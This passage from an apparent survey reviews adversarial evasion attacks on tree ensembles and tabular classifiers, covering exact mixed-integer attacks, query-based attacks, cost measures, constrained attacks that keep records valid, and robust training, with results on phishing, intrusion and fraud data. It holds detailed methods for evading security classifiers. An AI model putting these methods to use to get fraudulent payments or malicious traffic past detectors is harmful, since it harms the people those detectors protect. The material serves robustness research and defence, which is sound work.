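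Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, described a fast attack that limits the number of features changed. At each step, it makes the change to a single feature that moves the total score furthest towards the wrong answer, and it stops when the model's answer changes. To find each change, it goes through every tree once and ignores any leaf that would require changing more than one feature.

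One more option is to make the trees smooth enough for a gradient attack. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, replaced every test with a gradual transition. The one-test tree would then send an input down both branches at once, giving the fraud branch this weight:

1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 0.35)/s))

With s = 0.05, the weight at 0.40 is 0.73 and its slope is about 3.9, which gives a gradient attack a direction to follow. With s = 0.005, the smoothed tree is much closer to the original, but the slope falls to about 0.009. Increasing s therefore makes the gradient more useful but the smoothed tree less like the model being attacked. Castiglione and colleagues also add random noise to one feature at a time to help the search escape flat areas. Their attack cut a random forest's accuracy on a census income dataset from 78% to 7%, while random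 changes cut it to 44%. Two attacks that used only queries did nearly as well, at 7.2% and 7.6%. The budget was generous, since each feature could move by up to 20 percentile points of its distribution.

### Finding the smallest change exactly

Kantchelian and colleagues also showed how to find the smallest change that fools an ensemble. They express this as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers can handle such problems.

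The worked example is a tree with two features, three tests and four leaves. It first tests whether x₁ < 2. If so, it tests whether x₁ < 1, and otherwise it tests whether x₂ < 1.

| Leaf | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ < 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 ≤ x₁ < 2 | +1 |
| 3 | x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ < 1 | −1 |
| 4 | x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≥ 1 | +2 |

The original input is (0, 3), which reaches leaf 1 and gets a negative score. The attacker wants a score of at least zero.

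The program has a variable for each test, equal to 1 if the changed input passes and 0 if it fails: p₁ for x₁ < 2, p₂ for x₁ < 1 and p₃ for x₂ < 1. It also has a variable for each leaf, l₁ to l₄, which is 1 for the leaf that the input reaches and 0 for the others. Finally, d is the size of the change in the max norm. The solver minimises d under these constraints:

| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
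| p₂ ≤ p₁ | A number below 1 is also below 2 |
| l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1 | The input reaches exactly one leaf |
| l₁ + l₂ = p₁ | Passing the first test leads to leaf 1 or 2 |
| l₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₂ | The second test separates leaves 1 and 2 |
| l₃ ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − l₄ | The third test separates leaves 3 and 4 |
| −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0 | The answer changes |
| 2 − p₁ − p₂ ≤ d | d is at least the change to x₁ |
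| 2p₃ ≤ d | d is at least the change to x₂ |

The last two rows work because only a few distances matter. Starting from 0, the cheapest way to get x₁ into the range from 1 to 2 is to move it to 1, and the cheapest way to get it to 2 or above is to move it to 2. The expression 2 − p₁ − p₂ therefore equals 0, 1 or 2, depending on the range. The change to x₂ works in the same way: it costs nothing to leave x₂ at 3, and getting it below 1 costs 2. (Strictly, getting below 1 takes slightly more than 2, and Kantchelian and colleagues add a margin of 0.0001 in such cases.)

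Reaching leaf 2 requires a change of 1, and reaching leaf 4 requires a change of 2. Leaf 3 still gives a negative score. The best solution is therefore p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0, p₃ = 0, l₂ = 1 and d = 1, which changes the input from (0, 3) to (1, 3).

For an ensemble, each tree gets its own leaf variables, and the constraint on the model's prediction uses the sum of all the trees' scores. Trees that contain the same test share its variable, so the solver cannot pick leaves that contradict each other. Further constraints can keep the altered record valid. For example, if a category is stored as several columns, exactly one of which is 1, a single equation enforces that rule.

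*Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025), a survey, explains that any solution to such a program is a real adversarial example, and that if the solver proves none exists within the budget, the model is robust there. The survey describes similar programs for neural networks made of piecewise-linear units, so exact distances can be computed for these networks as well as for trees, although solving the programs can take a lot of computation.

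### How hard is the exact problem?

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding an input to which a tree ensemble gives a positive score is NP-complete, even if the input can be any distance from the original. The proof uses 3-SAT, another NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three conditions on true-or-false variables. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values meets at least one condition in every clause.

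The proof turns each variable into a feature, where a value above 0.5 means true, and each clause into a small tree. If the formula has m clauses, the leaf for a false clause scores −m and every other leaf scores +1. The total is m when all the clauses are true and at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 when at least one is false, so an input has a positive total exactly when it gives a solution to the formula. A proposed input is easy to check by running it through the trees, which completes the proof.

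Because the problem is NP-complete, no polynomial-time method can solve every case unless P = NP. Zhang and colleagues write that exact solutions require exponential time in general, but NP-completeness does not imply this, since the running time could fall between polynomial and exponential. NP-completeness also describes only the worst case, and Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the ensembles produced by ordinary training may be easy to attack in practice.

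Experiments have found both easy and hard cases. Zhang and colleagues attacked boosted trees on nine public datasets, and the table gives their results for four of them. Cube attacks trees by random search. Like Square Attack, it moves features to the limit of the budget and keeps changes that weaken the model's preference for the correct answer. Distances are averages in the max norm, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

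| Dataset | HopSkipJump | Cube | Leaf search | Exact | Leaf search, time per input | Exact, time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.256 | 0.530 | 0.235 | 0.222 | 0.001 s | 0.013 s |
| MNIST | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.24 s | 375 s |
| Forest cover types | 0.074 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.04 s | 10 min |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.04 s | 52 min |

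On MNIST, HopSkipJump overestimated the trees' robustness by a factor of about eight, and even the leaf search overestimated it by a factor of two. Of the two query attacks, HopSkipJump beat Cube on the breast cancer data but lost on the other three datasets. The exact figures for the three larger datasets come from only 50 inputs because the solver was so slow. When Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees to resist attack, the solver had not finished after a day.

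### The July 2026 comparison

In their follow-up study of July 2026, Rajhans and Khawarey tested ZOO, HopSkipJump and Square Attack on the same tree models. They used four security datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Records used | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URL | Phishing pages | 10,000 | 48 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Network intrusions | 82,332 | 43 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Attacks on connected devices | 40,000 | 10 |
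| HIKARI-2021 | Attacks in encrypted traffic | 20,000 | 83 |

They trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on each dataset. On the first two datasets, both models had 200 trees, with up to 12 levels per tree in the forest and 6 in XGBoost. On the others, both had 100 trees, with up to 8 levels in the forest and 5 in XGBoost. ZOO and Square Attack ran on 300 test records and HopSkipJump on 120, because it needs many queries. The largest budget was 0.3 standard deviations per feature. Except for clean accuracy, the figures below are Robustness Index values, which average accuracy over budgets from zero to that maximum.

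| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URL | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing URL | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
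| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

On the phishing data, ZOO left XGBoost's index within 0.001 of its clean accuracy, while Square Attack reduced it to 0.362 with fewer queries. A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, so the lowest figure in each row is the best estimate of robustness. In all eight rows, that figure comes from Square Attack. On UNSW-NB15, the random forest classified almost nothing correctly under Square Attack once the budget passed 0.167.

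The choice of attack also changes which model looks safer. Under ZOO, XGBoost appears more robust than the random forest on all four datasets. Under Square Attack, the random forest does better on three, though only slightly on NF-ToN-IoT, and XGBoost does better on UNSW-NB15.

Rajhans and Khawarey checked whether ZOO had been given too few queries. On the phishing data, they raised the share of features probed from 12% to 25%, 50% and then 100%, and XGBoost's index stayed at 0.970. In a separate test, they raised the number of steps from 20 to 200, and the index stayed at 0.920. The random forest's index fell slightly in both tests, from 0.957 to 0.926 with more features and from 0.843 to 0.820 with more steps. On UNSW-NB15, probing more features lowered XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above the 0.299 under Square Attack.

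They conclude that the failure is intrinsic to XGBoost's step-like output. But the tests changed how often ZOO probed and didn't establish whether wider probes would have worked, as they do for the one-test tree. They attribute ZOO's greater success against random forests to smoother boundaries, but a forest's output also consists of steps, and a simpler explanation is that the forests had more and smaller steps for a probe to cross. Since the forests also had deeper trees, the experiment can't separate the effect of averaging from that of depth.

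Their explanation for HopSkipJump's weaker results is that searching along a boundary gets harder as the number of features grows. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between XGBoost's index under HopSkipJump and under Square Attack doesn't grow steadily with the number of features. The gap is smallest, at 0.056, on the dataset with 10 features, but it is 0.507 with 43 features, 0.291 with 48 and 0.456 with 83. Dyrmishi and colleagues, reviewing the wider literature, also found no clear understanding of what makes gradient-free attacks effective on realistic tabular data.

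#### How reliable are the figures?

The figures in the main table come from single runs. Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the comparison of ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost with five random seeds, and the average gap ranged from 0.534 to 0.575 across the datasets, with standard deviations of at most 0.035. The large gap is therefore not due to chance, although the main table's 0.618 for the phishing data is somewhat higher than the five-seed average of 0.575. Small differences are less reliable. With 120 records, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so the forest's 0.805 and 0.793 on the phishing data are effectively equal.

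None of the attacks had to produce valid records, which matters most for the phishing result. Rajhans and Khawarey describe the 48 phishing features as having two or three values each. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the largest allowed change is 0.15, which is too small to cross a threshold halfway between the two values. The damage must come from thresholds much closer to one of the values, or from features with more values than this description suggests. In the first case, the attack depends on inputs such as 0.9 for a yes-or-no question, which no real web page could produce.

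Rajhans and Khawarey also trained the trees on examples from Square Attack. This raised XGBoost's index under that attack from 0.372 to 0.755 on the phishing data, and the random forest's from 0.184 to 0.340 on UNSW-NB15. The random forest got slightly worse on the phishing data, where its index fell from 0.769 to 0.720. The gains are mostly against the attack used in training, and a search designed for trees might find remaining weaknesses.

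The study is weaker evidence on how trees compare with neural networks, because the network faced different attacks. Rajhans and Khawarey attacked it only with FGSM and PGD, and only on the first two datasets. Its index was 0.610 under FGSM and 0.725 under PGD on the phishing data, and 0.692 and 0.733 on UNSW-NB15. They left out the query attacks because they considered attacks with access to gradients strictly stronger. That isn't always true in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Square Attack, which uses only queries, could outperform gradient-based attacks on standard image benchmarks. The PGD in this study was also weaker than FGSM because of its small steps. The network's 0.610 and XGBoost's 0.362 on the phishing data therefore come from different attacks as well as different models, and the study doesn't show how much of the gap is due to each.

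## How is the cost of an attack measured?

In the July 2026 study by Rajhans and Khawarey, no attack could move a feature by more than 0.3 standard deviations, so by that measure all the attacks cost the same. But ZOO could send 980 queries for each phishing record and budget, while Square Attack had 150. Papers use "cost" or "budget" for at least six things:

| Cost | Usual unit |
|---|---|
| Size of the change | A norm such as L∞, on some feature scale |
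| Number of features changed | A count, also called L0 |
| Queries | Requests to the target model |
| Computing time | Seconds |
| Knowledge and data | Access to the model's parameters, or records for training a source model |
| Real-world expense | Money |

Itzhakev and colleagues put some of these under the attacker's risk (how many features change, how far they move, and how many queries the attack sends) and others under the attacker's effort (time, data and computing). A transfer attack can be low in risk but high in effort, because it sends the target a single query but takes data and training time to prepare. A fraudster who sends thousands of queries may attract attention, but a bank testing its own model can send as many as it likes.

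### Four ways to measure a change

Suppose a loan application has four columns, each scaled from 0 to 1. One applicant raises the first column by 0.03 and lowers the second by 0.04. Another changes all four by 0.04.

| Norm | How to compute it | Two columns changed | Four columns changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Count the changed columns | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | Add up the sizes of the changes | 0.07 | 0.16 |
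| L2 | Square the changes, add them, take the square root | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| L∞ | Take the largest change | 0.04 | 0.04 |

(L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same.)

The two applications are equal under L∞ because it measures only the largest change, however many columns are altered. If an attacker moves d features by ε each, L∞ is ε, L1 is dε and L2 is ε√d. For the 48 phishing features at ε = 0.3, L1 is 14.4 and L2 is about 2.08. An attacker who used that whole L2 budget on one feature could move it about seven times as far as the L∞ budget allows.

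L∞ makes sense for images, where a faint change to every pixel is hard to see. In a table, each extra column changed may mean another document to forge, so L0 or L1 often reflects the attacker's effort better. However, L0 limits only how many columns change, so a changed column can take any value.

None of the four measures handles categorical features well. With the usual one-hot encoding, switching categories changes two columns by 1 each, so the L∞ size of the change is 1 whichever categories are involved. Any L∞ budget below 1 therefore rules out every switch, and a budget of 1 allows them all.

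### The scale behind ε

If an income column runs from 0 to 500,000 euros with a standard deviation of 25,000, a budget of 0.3 standard deviations lets an applicant misstate their income by 7,500 euros. A budget of 0.3 of the range allows 150,000 euros, which is 20 times as much, and a paper could report either as ε = 0.3. The range also depends heavily on extreme values, so one new applicant with an income of 5 million euros would raise the second budget tenfold for everybody.

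*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on neural networks for tabular data that divides each change by the feature's range and uses ε = 1/30. On this income column, that allows a change of about 16,700 euros, more than twice as much as 0.3 standard deviations, even though 1/30 is a much smaller number than 0.3. In the same experiments, ordinary PGD, which does not divide by the range, had a budget of 100.

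Itzhakev and colleagues argue that L2 and L∞ are meaningful only when all features are numeric and share a common scale, and they leave L∞ out of their evaluation. A common scale makes the numbers comparable, but it doesn't account for how hard each feature is to change. An attacker might need a forged payslip to change their recorded income by 0.3 standard deviations, and two years of waiting to change the age of their account by the same amount.

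### Query budgets

Rajhans and Khawarey gave ZOO 20 steps at each value of ε. Each step takes one query for the current record and one for each of its d features, so 20 steps take 20(d + 1) queries. They gave Square Attack 150 queries regardless of the number of features.

| Dataset | Features | ZOO queries | Square Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ToN-IoT | 10 | 220 | 150 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 43 | 880 | 150 |
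| Phishing URL | 48 | 980 | 150 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 83 | 1,680 | 150 |

HopSkipJump ran for 8 iterations with 20 random probes in each, or 160 queries. It also uses queries to find a starting point and to return to the decision boundary by binary search, but Rajhans and Khawarey don't state the total. If the binary search in each iteration took 10 queries, the total would be at least 240.

Unequal budgets do not undermine the main result, because ZOO did worse than Square Attack despite having more queries. They matter more for HopSkipJump, which had so few probes that its weak results may reflect the settings more than the method. Itzhakev and colleagues ran HopSkipJump for up to 50 iterations, starting with 500 probes in each, and it fooled tree models on 98–100% of records in two of their three datasets. However, they set no fixed limit on the size of the change, so the two sets of results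 are not directly comparable. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that Square Attack is the better of the two "given equivalent query budgets", but they did not match the budgets.

The fixed query limit also affects comparisons between datasets. Square Attack had 15 queries per feature on NF-ToN-IoT and fewer than two on HIKARI-2021, so it searched less thoroughly against models with many features.

### Rows that could not exist

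A change can be small in every norm and still produce an impossible record. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort the rules that a valid row must obey into four types:

- Some features are immutable. In their credit-scoring data, the lender controls 19 features, which a borrower therefore cannot change.
- Features have bounds. A network packet in their botnet data can hold at most 1,500 bytes.
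- Features have types, such as whole numbers or categories.
- Features are related. A borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total.

Some changes are possible in only one direction. In the botnet data, an attacker may add connections but not remove them. A norm cannot express this, because an increase and a decrease of the same size have the same norm.

CAPGD, a version of PGD by Simonetto and colleagues, subtracts a penalty for broken rules from the loss that the attack tries to raise. The penalty is zero for a valid row and grows as the row moves further from validity:

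| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a equals b | The difference between a and b |
| a is at most b | a − b if a is larger, otherwise 0 |
| Both of two rules hold | The sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two rules holds | The smaller of their penalties |

Suppose a loan must run for 36 or 60 months, and the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts. An attack produces a 40-month loan for someone with 7 open accounts out of a total of 5. The term is 4 months from the nearest allowed value and the open accounts exceed the total by 2, so the penalty is 4 + 2 = 6. Because the formula adds months to accounts, the scale of the features matters here too, and a violation measured in euros could easily outweigh the other two.

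Gradient steps rarely make two quantities exactly equal, so after each step CAPGD also repairs the row by recalculating any column that a rule defines in terms of others. For example, if a column must equal the number of credit records divided by the number of months, and a step leaves 12 records over 24 months, the repair sets the column to 0.5. On the credit data, one network kept 38.3% accuracy under attack without repairs and 27.1% with them. On the phishing and intensive-care data, repairs made almost no difference.

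MOEVA, an older attack, uses a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered rows, combines and mutates them, and selects those that come closest to fooling the model with a small, valid change. It needs no gradient, so it also works on trees. With Simonetto and colleagues' settings, it creates 10,000 candidate rows for each record (100 in each of 100 rounds), while CAPGD takes only 10 gradient steps from each starting point. CAA, their combined attack, runs CAPGD first and then runs MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed.

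Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid row as a failed attack. High accuracy under attack may therefore mean that the model is robust, or only that the attack could not build a valid row. On the botnet data, which has 360 rules, the CAPGD attack failed to lower the accuracy of any of the five networks tested, but the MOEVA attack cut one network's accuracy from 96.1% to zero.

#### Learning the rules from data

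Writing out the rules takes expert knowledge. CaFA instead uses a database tool to search the training data for combinations of values that almost never occur together, such as a web page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. The search accepts rules with a violation rate of up to 1%, so a few faulty records do not cause it to miss a useful one.

The attack then takes PGD steps scaled to each feature's range, rounds whole-number features, and switches categories as a unit. It repeats these steps, freezing the feature that contributes least each time, so that fewer features change. Finally, a constraint solver adjusts the row to fit the learned rules, changing as few features as possible and never more than half.

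Earlier researchers concluded that such rules make models more robust, because at most 60% of their attacks both fooled the model and obeyed the rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% with the same kind of rules, so much of the apparent protection came from the weakness of the earlier attacks. Learned rules can also be too loose, so that impossible rows count as successful attacks, or too strict, so that the attack misses rows a real attacker could produce.

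Itzhakev and colleagues handle related columns differently, using a regression model to predict what four dependent columns should contain after an attack changes a patient's record. This helps when the attacker knows that a column depends on others but doesn't know how.

### Computing time

CAPGD took no more than 9 seconds on any combination of network and dataset, while MOEVA took 48 to 165 seconds. An older graph search took nearly three hours in the slowest case. CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA where CAPGD succeeded on the easy records, but slightly slower on the botnet data, where CAPGD never succeeded and running it only added time.

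Giving an attack more computation can reduce a model's accuracy more than raising ε does. On the botnet data, the RLN network had 94.0% accuracy under CAA with an L2 budget ε of 0.5, and the same accuracy when Simonetto and colleagues raised ε to 5. Testing only different values of ε would have made the network look very robust, but its accuracy fell to zero when they instead raised the number of MOEVA rounds from 100 to 1,000.

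But a longer search does not always help. For one network on the credit data, MOEVA's success peaked at 100 rounds and then declined. Simonetto and colleagues found that the algorithm was discarding rows that had already worked as it balanced its several goals. A population ten times larger solved the problem.

### Putting a price on a change

In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained boosted trees to detect spam links on Twitter, taking into account what it would cost a spammer to change each feature. They rated the cost of raising and of lowering each of 25 features as negligible, low, medium or high. For instance, a spammer can cheaply register more domain names but needs expensive servers to spread the landing pages over more machines.

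These ratings set how far the training algorithm assumes an attacker can move each feature. In the most successful model, the limits were 12% of the feature's maximum for negligible-cost changes, 6% for low, 3% for medium and zero for high. For each possible threshold, the algorithm finds the records an attacker could push across it and assigns each to whichever side makes the split worse. It then chooses the threshold that best separates the classes after these assignments.

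Chen and colleagues tested the models by using an exact solver to find the lowest-cost way to evade each one. A unit of change cost 1, 2 or 4 for the first three ratings, respectively, and changes rated high-cost were forbidden.

| Training | Accuracy | False positive rate | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| L∞, ε = 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
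| L∞, ε = 0.05 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 |
| L∞, ε = 0.1 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |
| Cost-aware | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |

The model with cost-aware training was 10.6 times as expensive to evade as the ordinary model. Two of the L∞ models were even more expensive to evade but raised many more false alarms, so the advantage of cost-aware training is a better trade-off between evasion cost and false alarms. Cost-aware training still increased false alarms from about 630 to about 2,900 on the 71,070 harmless tweets in the test set. The cost-aware model also had 150 trees, compared with 30 in the ordinary one, so the training method may not explain the whole difference between them.

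The costs in this table are weighted sums of feature changes, not money. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, use actual prices where they can estimate them. They define an attack's utility as the attacker's gain minus the cost of the changes, and assume that the attacker attacks only if the utility reaches some minimum.

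If disguising a fraudulent payment costs $250, a fraudster loses $50 by disguising a $200 payment but earns $1,750 by disguising a $2,000 one. A test that limits every attacker to spending $100 would count both payments as safe, even though the second is worth attacking. The utility rule gives each record its own budget, equal to the possible gain minus the attacker's minimum profit.

Kireev and colleagues tested this approach on bot accounts, card payments and home loans. In the payment data, they assumed that a fraudster could change only the card type, email domain and device. Their attack changes one feature at a time, each time picking the change that most raises the model's score for the attacker's preferred answer per dollar spent. The attack only needs to query the model, so they could run it on logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network. They found that a defence built around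 the same cost limit for every record can leave a model weaker against attackers who seek profit. Defences built around profit worked well against both these attackers and those with a fixed cost limit.

Prices are hard for a defender to estimate, but a lower bound is enough, because a model that withstands attackers when a change costs them $50 also withstands them when it costs more.

### Are small-norm attacks realistic?

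The main objection to small-norm budgets in security and finance is that they include impossible rows and leave out large changes that an attacker would make. Kireev and colleagues point out that a fraudster has no reason to keep a payment close to $200 if $2,000 also gets through. In their view, a change only has to be possible and worth its cost, even if the new record is easy to tell from the old one.

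Norms are usually defended as a worst-case measure, because if no change within a budget ε can fool a model, no valid change within that budget can either. Using a norm also avoids guesses about prices, although Kireev and colleagues reply that choosing a sensible ε takes knowledge of the field too. In finance, Simonetto and colleagues keep an L2 limit partly because staff who check decisions by hand might notice a large change.

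The worst-case argument is sound for changes within the budget if the attack finds every damaging one. An exact solver can do this, but the attacks in the July 2026 study could not. Ignoring the rules made those attacks look more damaging than valid ones would be, while small query budgets made them look less damaging than the true worst case. Because these errors run in opposite directions, the study's robustness figures are neither upper nor lower bounds on how hard a realistic attack would be, although Rajhans and Khawarey describe them as conservative bounds. Their case is stronger for the phishing data, because the attacker builds the page and so controls most of its features. In network traffic, the number of packets limits the number of bytes, so an attack that changes the two separately can produce values that no real traffic could have.

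## Which model families are weakest when each is attacked directly?

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues found that boosted trees and random forests were easier to fool than logistic regression, a neural network or a support vector machine. They computed the smallest input changes that fool the trees exactly, so the trees' poor results don't depend on how well a particular attack works on trees. But they tested only one image task, and tests on tabular data have since produced several different rankings.

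### The digit benchmark

The models had to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. The dataset had 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images, each with 784 pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

| Model | Details | Distance to the nearest adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1,000 trees of up to four levels, built with XGBoost | Exact |
| Random forest | Many trees trained separately | Exact |
| Logistic regression | Two versions, with different penalties on large weights | Exact |
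| Polytope machine | Takes the largest of 30 linear scores for each class | Exact |
| Neural network | Three hidden layers of 40, 30 and 20 units | Upper bound |
| Kernel support vector machine | Compares the image with training examples | Upper bound |

(In an early version of the benchmark, the solver ran out of time on the L2 distances for the boosted trees and the polytope machine, so those were upper bounds too.)

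Kantchelian and colleagues measured the distances on 100 test images that every model classified correctly. The tree ensembles were the easiest to fool under all four norms, although the boosted trees were among the most accurate models. The support vector machine appeared hardest to fool, and the neural network and the polytope machine were about equal. Of the two logistic regression models, the one with an L1 penalty was clearly weaker. This penalty concentrates large weights on a few pixels, so small changes to those pixels shift the score a lot.

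Changing as few as 8 pixels fooled the boosted trees, compared with about 15 for the polytope machine. For the other norms, Chen and colleagues' 2019 study of robust trees gives figures for boosted trees trained on the same task with the same number of trees, depth and learning rate. The exact average distance needed to fool them was 0.721 in L1, less than it takes to turn one black pixel white. It was 0.182 in L2 and 0.064 in L∞, the latter being about 16 steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

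Logistic regression and the polytope machine were harder to fool than the trees, and this ranking is reliable because the distances are exact. The ranking is less certain for the neural network and the support vector machine. Kantchelian and colleagues attacked those two by gradient descent, so their true distances may be shorter than reported.

The trees' weakness is also partly due to the images. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) report that more than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, so any threshold between those values separates them equally well. Ordinary training of boosted trees put many thresholds very close to 0 or 1, where a tiny change to a pixel can cross them. When they trained trees to resist changes of up to 0.3, almost all the thresholds ended up between 0.3 and 0.7, where changes of that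 size to a pixel at 0 or 1 could not cross them. Trees can therefore do much better on this task, but ordinary training does not favor the safer thresholds.

### Boosted trees against random forests

Chen and colleagues also trained random forests and measured exact distances for them, so different kinds of tree models can be compared. The figures are average L∞ distances, with features scaled from 0 to 1. The last two columns are for trees trained to resist attack.

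| Dataset | Boosted trees | Random forest | Boosted trees, robust training | Random forest, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.201 | 0.244 | 0.406 | 0.396 |
| Diabetes | 0.047 | 0.072 | 0.114 | 0.154 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.064 | 0.121 | 0.315 | 0.341 |

With ordinary training, the forest was harder to fool than the boosted trees on all three datasets, and its average distance on the digits was almost twice as large as theirs. This fits the July 2026 study by Rajhans and Khawarey, in which forests did better than XGBoost under Square Attack on three of four datasets. With robust training, the difference on the digits nearly disappeared, and the boosted trees were slightly harder to fool on the breast cancer data.

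Besides combining their trees differently, the boosted models and the forests differed in number of trees or in accuracy. The boosted model had 4 trees and the forest 60 on the breast cancer data, and 20 and 60 on the diabetes data. Both digit models had 1,000 trees, but the forest was 98.3% accurate and the boosted model 99.8%.

The number of trees can greatly affect the result. Chen and colleagues measured boosted models at different stages of training with an attack that only uses queries. On the full set of ten digits, the average distance rose from 0.033 with 20 trees to 0.072 with 200. On forest cover type data, it fell from 0.066 to 0.055 over the same range. The size of the boosted model could therefore change how it compares with a forest.

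### Certified error: trees against convolutional networks

When an exact solver would be too slow, researchers can instead try to prove that some inputs are safe, meaning that no change within the budget would make the model get them wrong. The certified robust error is the share of test inputs without such a proof, including those the model gets wrong unchanged. The true robust error is at least the error rate an attack achieves and at most the certified robust error.

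Andriushchenko and Hein certify a tree ensemble by finding the worst leaf an attacker could reach in each tree and adding up the scores of those leaves. If the total still gives the correct class, the input is safe. The method is fast because it treats each tree separately, but for the same reason it can fail to certify inputs that are safe.

Suppose an input has one feature with the value 0.50, an attacker can change it by up to 0.10, and a positive score is correct. Tree A gives +2 up to 0.55 and −1 above that. Tree B gives −1 below 0.45 and +2 from there upwards. The method adds the worst leaf from each tree and gets −2, so it can't certify the input. But the input is safe, because no value is both above 0.55 and below 0.45, and the lowest score the attacker can reach is −1 + 2 = +1. If the worst leaves were worth +0.5 each, their total would be +1 and the method would prove the input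 safe.

Andriushchenko and Hein can compute the robust error exactly for stumps, which are trees with a single test. They group the stumps by the feature each one tests, then find the worst value of each feature within the budget. They can choose these values independently because an L∞ budget limits each feature separately.

For deeper trees, how close the bound is to the true error depends on how the trees were trained. On the 2s and 6s with a budget of 0.3, ordinary boosted trees had a certified error of 100%, while an exact solver found a true robust error of 89.6%. Trees that Andriushchenko and Hein trained to keep the bound low had a certified error of 4.1% and a true robust error of 3.8%.

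They compared these robust trees with convolutional networks trained for provable robustness in papers led by Gowal, Xiao, Wong, Croce and Dvijotham. Convolutional networks are the usual choice for images. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean error | Robust error, lower bound | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Boosted trees | 2.68% | 12.46% | 12.46% |
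| | Network (Gowal) | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| | Network (Xiao) | 2.67% | 7.95% | 19.32% |
| | Network (Wong) | 13.52% | 26.16% | 26.92% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Boosted trees | 14.15% | 23.17% | 23.17% |
| | Network (Croce) | 14.50% | 26.60% | 30.70% |
| | Network (Wong) | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Boosted trees | 58.46% | 74.69% | 74.69% |
| | Network (Gowal) | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |
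| | Network (Dvijotham) | 59.38% | 67.68% | 70.79% |
| | Network (Wong) | 71.33% | not reported | 78.22% |
| | Network (Xiao) | 59.55% | 73.22% | 79.73% |

The two bounds are equal for the trees, so their robust error is known exactly. On Fashion-MNIST, it is below the lower bound of both networks, so the trees were more robust than either. On MNIST, the trees were less robust than Gowal's network but more robust than Wong's. Xiao's network has a higher certified error than the trees, but its true error is between 7.95% and 19.32%, so it may be more robust than they are. On CIFAR-10, two networks were definitely more robust than the trees, and the other two could be better or worse.

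Robust training moved trees from last place to the middle of the ranking in the digit benchmark, even though networks normally have a large advantage on images. Andriushchenko and Hein suggest that training for provable robustness restricted the networks so much that they did no better than simple trees that use pixels one at a time. The networks date from 2019 or earlier, so the comparison provides little evidence about later ones. Andriushchenko and Hein consider their trees better suited to tabular data, but used images because work on robust networks had no established tabular datasets.

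### Credit, phishing and intensive-care data

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on three tabular datasets. The datasets and the five ordinary networks come from TabularBench, a 2024 benchmark for testing deep learning models on tabular data under attack. Of these networks, STG learns which features to ignore, and RLN learns how strongly to penalise its different weights. TabNet and TabTransformer use attention to determine which features matter, and VIME learns partly by filling in missing values.

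*TabPFNv2* and *TabICL* are tabular foundation models pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables. To use one on a new task, a bank or hospital gives it labelled records as context along with the record to classify, and the model predicts the label without further training.

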